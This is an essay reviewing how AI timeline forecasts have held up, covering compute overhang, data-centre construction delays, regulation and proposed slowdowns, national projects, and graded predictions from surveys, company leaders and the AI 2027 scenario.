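Cotra agreed that AI companies would use such engineers well before the rest of the economy, but she expected a slower start. A system that seemed to be doing an engineer's job wouldn't immediately make research ten times as fast. Companies would first fit it into their existing routines, then use it to improve itself, and then change the routines to make better use of it. Since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would become valuable products.

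Events since then support Kokotajlo on who would benefit first. By late 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, while only a quarter of US businesses used AI at all. Events also support Cotra on the slow start. Kokotajlo already thought GPT-4 was pretty good at coding in 2023, but Anthropic's progress didn't speed up noticeably until late 2025.

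### When the easy computing power runs out

In 2023 there was a compute overhang, meaning that companies could train much larger models on chips that were already for sale. The overhang existed because the biggest training runs had until recently cost very little by the standards of large technology companies. A company that has spent $100 million on one training run can spend $1 billion on the next by buying a larger share of the existing chip supply, without anyone building a new factory.

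Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. She thought progress would continue, but more slowly, once growth depended on new construction.

Habryka noticed that people who expect the overhang to be enough for AGI tend to give early dates, while others give much later ones, and few dates in between seem likely. A small change in Cotra's estimate of the computing power required would therefore move much of her probability from late dates to early ones. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before the overhang ran out, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterwards.

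AI developers now seem to have used up the cheapest part of the overhang. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware. In late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, it had 1,246 megawatts of server power, which would cost about $55 billion at the typical price.

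In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need other sources of money to cover it. But an August study of Anthropic's plans on the same site concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

The next tenfold increase in the largest site's computing capacity will be much harder. Since mid-2024, that capacity has doubled about every seven months, and the site's power capacity has doubled about every ten months. At those rates, reaching ten times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would take 23 months and about five times the power. The site would need more than 6 gigawatts and cost around $275 billion.

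None of the main projects under way is nearly that big. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Either the growth of single sites will slow or companies must start much larger ones soon. They still have time, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies can also spread their work over several sites.

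Chip factories usually take longer to plan and build than data centres. But if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it will run on chips from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. Slow factory construction is therefore a weak objection to forecasts for the next year or two, but a much stronger one to forecasts for the early 2030s.

### Promised and actual dates for AI data centres

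Announcements often don't specify whether a gigawatt figure covers the computers alone or the whole site, which typically needs about 1.3 times as much power because of cooling and other equipment. Outsiders estimate both figures, mostly from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

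In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total power. The next table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of computer power a year later, multiplied by 1.3. The crossing dates are approximate because they come from the computing capacity that Epoch AI recorded at each site during the year.

| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Total power in late November 2026 | When it passed 1 gigawatt |
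|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1.3 gigawatts | February or March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 1.6 gigawatts | Between April and September 2026 |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8 gigawatts | Not yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.9 gigawatts | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 gigawatts | By early November 2026 |

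At least four of the five sites were late, although Epoch AI had based its forecasts on construction progress as well as companies' statements. A change in counting explains some of Meta's shortfall. In April 2026, Epoch stopped counting five buildings and a tent at Meta's Prometheus site after learning that they weren't used for the AI hardware it had assumed, according to its *Changelog*.

Musk's two sites in Memphis have very different records. In May 2024 he told investors he wanted xAI's first supercomputer running by autumn 2025, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024). In early September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus was already online with 100,000 Nvidia chips, about a year early. Musk said the work had taken 122 days.

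In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt and, according to Teslarati, that it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. But 3DTested reported that Epoch's satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. The site probably didn't pass 1.5 gigawatts of total power until the autumn, about half a year later than he had said.

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres across the United States. The Information reported that its first site, at Abilene in Texas, should have 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that half of this was already running. Five days later Epoch cut that figure to about a quarter, because an Oracle post implied a much lower number, and moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

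By early November, Abilene seems to have had almost all of its planned capacity. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024 and should have taken about two years. It took about 1.2 times as long, which is also the average for transport projects. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first buildings were running within 12 months, faster than at any other site Cleanview had measured. But building so quickly also made the site less reliable, and power and cooling faults took it offline for days at a time during the first winter.

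Less experienced builders have missed their dates by more. A developer in New Jersey promised the cloud company Nebius its first 50 megawatts in four months but took ten or eleven, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the building. Even ten or eleven months was very fast by industry standards.

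Estimates of the share of data centres running late differ because they cover different projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centres due to open in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction in February, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

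Knuhtsen and his colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts, so they have a reason to criticise a rival's. They reply that most of these projects were never going to open in 2026, since many had no financing, equipment or connection to the grid. In six months, they had changed their forecast of the capacity that large technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1%. Both firms could be right, because press releases are a poor guide to when a data centre will open, but forecasters who check permits and satellite images can predict total capacity fairly well.

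Companies are building data centers faster than before, but they are still promising to finish them sooner than they can. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which covers 138 projects and comes from the satellite-data company SynMax, reports that building times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. But SynMax's images also suggested that some major projects would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

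### Have late data centres slowed AI progress?

The largest AI data center has kept growing on trend even though individual projects have been late. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Extending its trend line from August 2024, which doubles every seven months, gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for late November 2026, and Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million.

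One reason is competition. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI have each owned the largest site since 2024, so when one company's project was late, another's could take the lead. The trend line is also based on the dates when sites actually opened, so it already includes the usual delays.

A late data centre also delays capability by less time than the data centre itself is delayed. A company's effective compute might grow 24-fold a year, fourfold from chips and sixfold from better algorithms. If its new chips arrive four months late, it has about 1.6 times less computing power than it planned, a gap it closes in less than two months at 24-fold annual growth. But researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so late chips slow that work too, and the delay is probably between two and four months.

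AI's test scores and time horizons rose faster than their earlier trends in 2026, even though these sites were running late. Progress might have been faster still if every site had been on time, but the delays didn't stop it from accelerating.

Growth could slow more from 2027. In Epoch AI's June list of future sites, the largest in January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The trend line gives about 5.2 million for that date, so the plans are three or four months behind it even without delays. Projects that began after June could close the gap.

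### Regulation and the number of people involved

The forecasters in the 2023 conversation hadn't examined government action closely. Kokotajlo said he was "guilty of assuming" that governments and companies wouldn't slow AI down by more than a year. He still mostly believed this, although he hoped they would slow it by several years or more. His opponents' timelines differed from his by decades, so a delay of a few years from regulation hadn't seemed worth investigating.

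Cotra expected delay even if nobody campaigned about the dangers of AI. She thought that as any technology becomes important, more people gain a stake in it, companies become more careful about their reputations, and governments introduce rules. Erdil agreed that regulation, poor coordination or a shortage of capital could matter, but he was more worried about obstacles that nobody had thought of.

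The Stargate site in New Mexico shows how this kind of drag builds up. Its developers planned two gas power stations on the site, each just below the pollution limit that would have triggered a stricter review. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe what happened next:

- In December 2025, state officials found that both power stations could pollute well above the limit.
- In March 2026, after more than 7,000 public comments, the officials postponed their decision by three months and ordered a hearing. The same month, the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land.
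- In April, Oracle replaced the turbines in its application with cleaner fuel cells, which still needed the pipeline.
- In May, the federal energy regulator began a full review of the pipeline, which made the planned opening in August impossible.

The site was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026. In June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the first power until 2029. In September, Oracle notified the developer that energy delays were an event outside its control (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Each authority was only doing its usual job, and nobody had banned the project.

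Opposition elsewhere has had less effect. By April 2026, politicians in at least 12 states had introduced bills to freeze new data centres, and four counties in Indiana had passed freezes. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these places had few or no data centres planned for 2026. Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity planned.

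A freeze in Texas matters more, because Epoch AI tracks more large AI data centres there than in any other state. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reports that a freeze on state permits could push the final decision on a gas-powered Microsoft site into 2027. Local opposition is probably one of the better reasons to expect slower growth in computing power towards the end of the decade, though it can have little effect on data centres that are already running.

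### A deliberate slowdown

Three years ago, Kokotajlo said he assumed at most a year of delay. No government has imposed a delay that long, but politicians are now discussing much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

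Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could delay products without delaying research, since a company could presumably keep using an unreleased model to develop the next one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further and would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it in early December, those measures would have started in mid-2028, after Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher.

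Companies could also slow down by themselves, but competition makes this unlikely. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

Some people with the shortest timelines are asking for a slowdown that would make AI arrive later than they forecast. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

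They have in mind the agreement in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project is recommending this plan, not predicting it, though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that companies in several countries would keep developing AI under a "verified slowdown", so that the last stage takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

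The ten-year delay applies to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI still changes society enormously before then, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Such an agreement, if successful, could therefore make forecasts of superintelligence ten years too early while hardly affecting the accuracy of forecasts of transformative AI.

Whether governments could enforce such a deal depends partly on what they can detect. Large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Smaller ones are harder to find, and satellites can't detect improvements in algorithms. The plan also has political opponents. Semafor reports criticism from people who want AI to develop faster and who dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers".

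A pause that ended early might delay AI by less than its own length. If factories kept making chips while companies stopped training larger models, the unused chips would create a new compute overhang. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year. After three more years at that rate, companies could buy about 16 times as much computing power a year as when the pause began. They could then catch up quickly, unless the agreement also limited chip production.

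A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown with a weighted average, as they would for doubt about a model. For example, with invented numbers, someone might give a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance that governments will slow AI enough to prevent AGI by then. Their overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so their median moves past 2030. This adjustment accounts for a decision to go slower, so it is separate from any correction for the planning fallacy, which is a mistake about how long the work takes.

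### Would a single national project be faster?

A government might also try to speed up AI by bringing its country's AI companies into one project. Companies now keep their best ideas secret, so they repeat one another's experiments and mistakes. In a single project, they could share those ideas and combine their chips, and the government could help them get land, power and permits.

Combining chips would bring a substantial but one-time gain. Epoch AI estimates that in late November, the five sites with the most computing capacity had 3.3 times as much as Colossus 2 alone. At the recent rate, the largest site would grow by the same factor in about a year. The project would gain less than this in practice, because the companies' customers already use some of the capacity. The sites are also far apart and some use different kinds of chip, so it would be hard to use them all for one training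 run.

Merging rival companies would also cause delays. Brooks's law would apply to thousands of people who had never worked together and who used different software. Security clearances could exclude many foreign researchers. A single project might also lose the protection that competition now provides against one company's mistakes.

The project's purpose could matter more than any of this. A government that wanted to beat China would tell the project to hurry, while one that feared losing control of AI might create a project to slow development down. A race between national projects could also lead rivals to sabotage each other's work.

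International projects have to satisfy even more people. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, agreed in 2006 to build it and expected to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. Each member makes some of the parts, so the project has to fit together components from many countries as well as solve hard engineering problems. A joint AI project organized this way would probably be slow even if nobody was trying to slow it down.

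### The Manhattan and Apollo projects

Some large government projects have moved quickly. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people. In 1944 its scientists found that their first design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, and within about a year they had developed and tested a different one.

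President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA made the first landing in July 1969. A fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 and stopped crewed flights for 21 months, but Apollo still met its deadline with five months to spare.

Both projects had overriding political priority and an unambiguous goal, and both spent heavily to save time. The Manhattan Project simultaneously built several kinds of plant for producing bomb material, because nobody knew which would work. Someone who argues that AGI must take decades simply because it requires a huge coordinated effort has to explain why these projects didn't take decades.

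Even the atomic bomb took longer than some experts had predicted. In July 1941, a British government committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It was ready in the summer of 1945, so it took about 1.6 times as long as estimated. Part of the delay came about because large-scale work didn't begin until 1942.

The comparison with AI is unfair, partly because people remember these projects for having succeeded, which makes them a poor sample of ambitious government programmes. AI companies are also already spending on a similar scale. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, or more than $250 billion in today's money, and the plan for Stargate alone is $500 billion. A government therefore has less room to add money and urgency to AI now than it had with nuclear physics in 1942.

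The Manhattan Project and Apollo also started from better-understood science. By 1942, physicists understood chain reactions well enough to estimate roughly how much uranium a bomb would need. Apollo's engineers knew the laws of motion and already had working rockets. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what it takes to build AGI.

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that reasoned by formal logic. It hoped these would lead to intelligent machines. The researchers built the computers, but the programme fell far short of that goal. If AGI needs only more of the training and engineering that companies already do, the Manhattan Project is the better comparison. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, a large project could spend its whole budget on the wrong design.

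## Have AI forecasts so far been too early or too late?

If the planning fallacy applied to AI forecasts, events would keep happening later than predicted. Enough dated forecasts have now come due to check this, and most of those made since late 2024 predicted events later than they happened. Researchers, superforecasters and the public expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders and *AI 2027* predicted some things too soon, usually by months.

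### Surveys and forecasting panels

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he underestimated it too. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

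People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who answered a survey by the newsletter AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives some of their median forecasts alongside those of other groups. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

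| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve a famous open maths problem? | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest respondents, around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
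| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics was the furthest off. They expected the milestone to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

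Experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low, but only by a few problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, so GPT-5.2 seems to have reached it five years early. But a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the score was based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

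Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. Starting from 2%, someone who expects the score to gain two points each period will forecast 10% after four periods, while someone who expects it to double each period will forecast 32%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

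The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion in combined revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast that was too low, at $19 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted next year's scores about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy on such forecasts is weak evidence that someone is right about AGI. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree more about what high scores mean for real work than about how fast scores will rise.

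### Company leaders

Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too early. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast as generously as possible, as applying only to Anthropic, and concluded that it still hadn't come true. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited it expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that Amodei had been less wrong than expected, though not exactly right.

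AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the same forecast as a plain miss. The site follows 12 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Besides Amodei's, the misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

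This record looks much worse than Todd's account because the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. Cautious forecasts of slow progress rarely become famous, even when they are badly wrong. The site also counts a forecast that missed by a few months the same as one that missed by decades.

The most ambitious company forecasts are still open, including Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027. That prediction may well have been too early, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to have clearly falsified it by mid-2027. The post's own forecasts seem to have been slightly too late. It expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and would usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer a full day. METR's measurements suggest that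 AI had probably reached both levels by late 2026.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains dozens of specific, checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to 75%, which would shorten the 18 months to 16. In August, an update by Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%, or 13 to 17 months.

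These averages combine very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had companies reaching that level in June. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Revenue has since exceeded the scenario's predictions by a wider margin. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

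The score also depends on what counts as a prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging the categories of prediction gave 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, and averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. For the August grading, the authors removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed SWE-bench score, which may explain part of the apparent improvement.

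Some predictions that don't affect the pace of research also failed. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading American company protects itself against skilled criminal hackers, but neither seems to have happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would worry about AI. The authors thought AI had become much more prominent than their chosen survey indicated. A commenter replied that they were judging from the people around them, and one of the authors agreed that readers should trust the survey over the authors' impression.

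In August the authors thought the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they thought it was five months ahead. AI could hardly have improved that much in three months, so most of the change must be in the estimate. Because the grading rests partly on this hard-to-measure quantity, it is a rough guide to the pace of progress.

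The fact that events are running behind the scenario doesn't prove bias either. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. An event has a better than even chance of happening after any date earlier than its median, so even an unbiased forecaster who publishes such a date should expect to be too early more often than not.

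### How the authors' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians over the years are a better test, because a median should be too early about as often as it is too late. The next table shows their medians for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, which reconstructed the oldest one from a probability that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

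| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

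During 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about three and a half years later. At the start of the year he thought AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later he thought it was about five years away. AI progress sped up in 2025, but Kokotajlo had expected even faster progress. According to ryan_greenblatt, METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Kokotajlo also gave weight to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland moved his dates later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

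In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, the milestone for software engineering, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August it was January 2030, and Kokotajlo's was November 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues. The group's November update moved the dates earlier again.

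Over the whole period, forecasters don't seem to have kept pushing their dates back. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, and five years later his median for AGI was the end of 2030. The two events are not quite the same, but his estimate of the time left fell from ten years in 2020 to five in 2026, as it should if a forecast is stable. Lifland's median moved 27 years earlier between 2021 and April 2026. His largest mistakes were forecasts that were too late, and he said in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks.

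In April 2025 the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he was glad he had, because the later date looked more accurate. But the forecasts for 2027 that he and his colleagues published in November suggest that the model's date may have been closer.

News reports are an unreliable guide to these revisions. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Several had also mistaken the default date on the project's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's opinion. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2034 in January. His median that month was actually December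 2030, and he had since moved it earlier.

### The 2023 conversation, three years on

In the conversation that Habryka hosted in November 2023, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario with a date for each stage. When he returned to it in 2026, he thought that AI was roughly at the fourth stage, when millions of people treat it as a co-worker. He then conceded that it might be between the third and the fourth. One person suggested in reply that the scenario fitted well if every wait was 1.7 times as long. In the table, each wait runs from mid-November 2023 to the middle of the quarter.

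| Stage | Date in the scenario | Date suggested in the reply | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a general assistant | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 | 2.0 |
| A still bigger and better model | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6 |
| Millions treat AI as a co-worker | Third quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (expected) | 1.7 |

These ratios are close to those for students' assignments, and the forecast was made of imagined steps, so the planning fallacy is a natural explanation. The scenario's last two stages have also missed their dates. AI was supposed to do nearly all of a company's AI research by early 2026 and become superintelligent that summer. If both waits are also 1.7 times as long as forecast, these stages will arrive in about September 2027 and July 2028.

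But Kokotajlo has said his real prediction was the same sequence of events stretched by one or two years, so the last stage would take 1.4 to 1.7 times as long to arrive as in the scenario. Events so far are therefore near the late end of what he expected.

The stages were also vague. Erdil correctly warned in 2023 that people would struggle to agree on whether each one had been reached. He had said that reaching the fourth stage would raise his probability of AGI by 2027 from 6% to 30%. By 2026 he no longer remembered how he had interpreted that stage, but thought he must have had something more impressive in mind. Programmers now hand over long tasks to AI, while many other people still don't trust it with their shopping or passwords.

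Erdil's own guesses were too late. In 2023 he expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it took 20 months. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he recalls being too pessimistic about mathematics and the revenue of the leading AI companies. He had imagined one of them earning $30 billion a year by 2033, less than half of what Anthropic was earning in September 2026. He later called his predictions about the rate of progress consistently too bearish, and he blames this on allowing for the possibility that the current approach to AI would stall. He now puts the pace of progress at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he expected in 2023. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress at least that fast in about one of every four or five cases, so the pace was surprising but doesn't refute his forecast.

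Erdil and Kokotajlo also identified a disagreement that could be settled sooner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within four years AI would probably be able to do the programming for most of these experiments, while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could handle all the engineering for two research projects, though their scientific judgement was poor. This appears to favour Kokotajlo's forecast, since he needs AI only for the engineering.

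Ajeya Cotra forecast some advances too late and others too early. After the conversation, she helped fund new benchmarks with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to need two or three years to master them, since an earlier maths benchmark had lasted about two and a half years. By early 2025, they seemed likely to last only one to one and a half years. But the everyday assistant she had expected by then still didn't exist.

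Cotra then underestimated AI progress in coding again. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. By November the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but her January forecast looks too low and her March one may be too high.

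### Older forecasts that came too early

Over a longer period, most of the famous wrong forecasts were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years after that prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Hans Moravec's date for matching the human brain, which was about 2010 according to Erdil's second-hand account, has also passed.

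Self-driving cars came late as well, because the rare situations that Cotra mentioned took years to handle. In 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but the company missed that date. Hinton also underestimated what was left to automate, since a radiologist's job involves much more than reading scans.

These forecasts concern whole jobs or human-level intelligence, and the delays are much longer than those in most construction projects. The planning fallacy explains only some of these delays. The carmakers' engineering plans ran late, but Simon and Moravec mainly misjudged how much ability or computing power their milestones required. Today's forecasters could make the same mistake, because they also have to guess what an Automated Coder or AGI requires.

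### Scores, usefulness and the final milestone

Perhaps forecasts of test scores tend to be too late while forecasts of practical effects tend to be too early. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models are becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", but more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict. Two forecasts of practical effects support him. Cotra expected an AI assistant that did not arrive, and respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

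Other measures of use don't fit so well. Revenue has beaten nearly every forecast, including the one in *AI 2027*, and people rarely keep paying for something they don't find useful. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. So far, use has grown faster than expected where AI works well, especially in programming, and more slowly where people would have to trust it with varied everyday tasks.

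AGI forecasts can't yet fairly test whether forecasters tend to be too early or too late. A prediction of AGI in 2025 has already proved too early, while a prediction of 2075 may be 45 years too late, but nobody can show this until AGI arrives. A list of AGI forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain only early ones, however good or bad forecasters were as a group. Benchmark forecasts have the opposite problem, because a model can beat a score predicted for 2030 years ahead of time, but a prediction that is too high can't fail until 2030.

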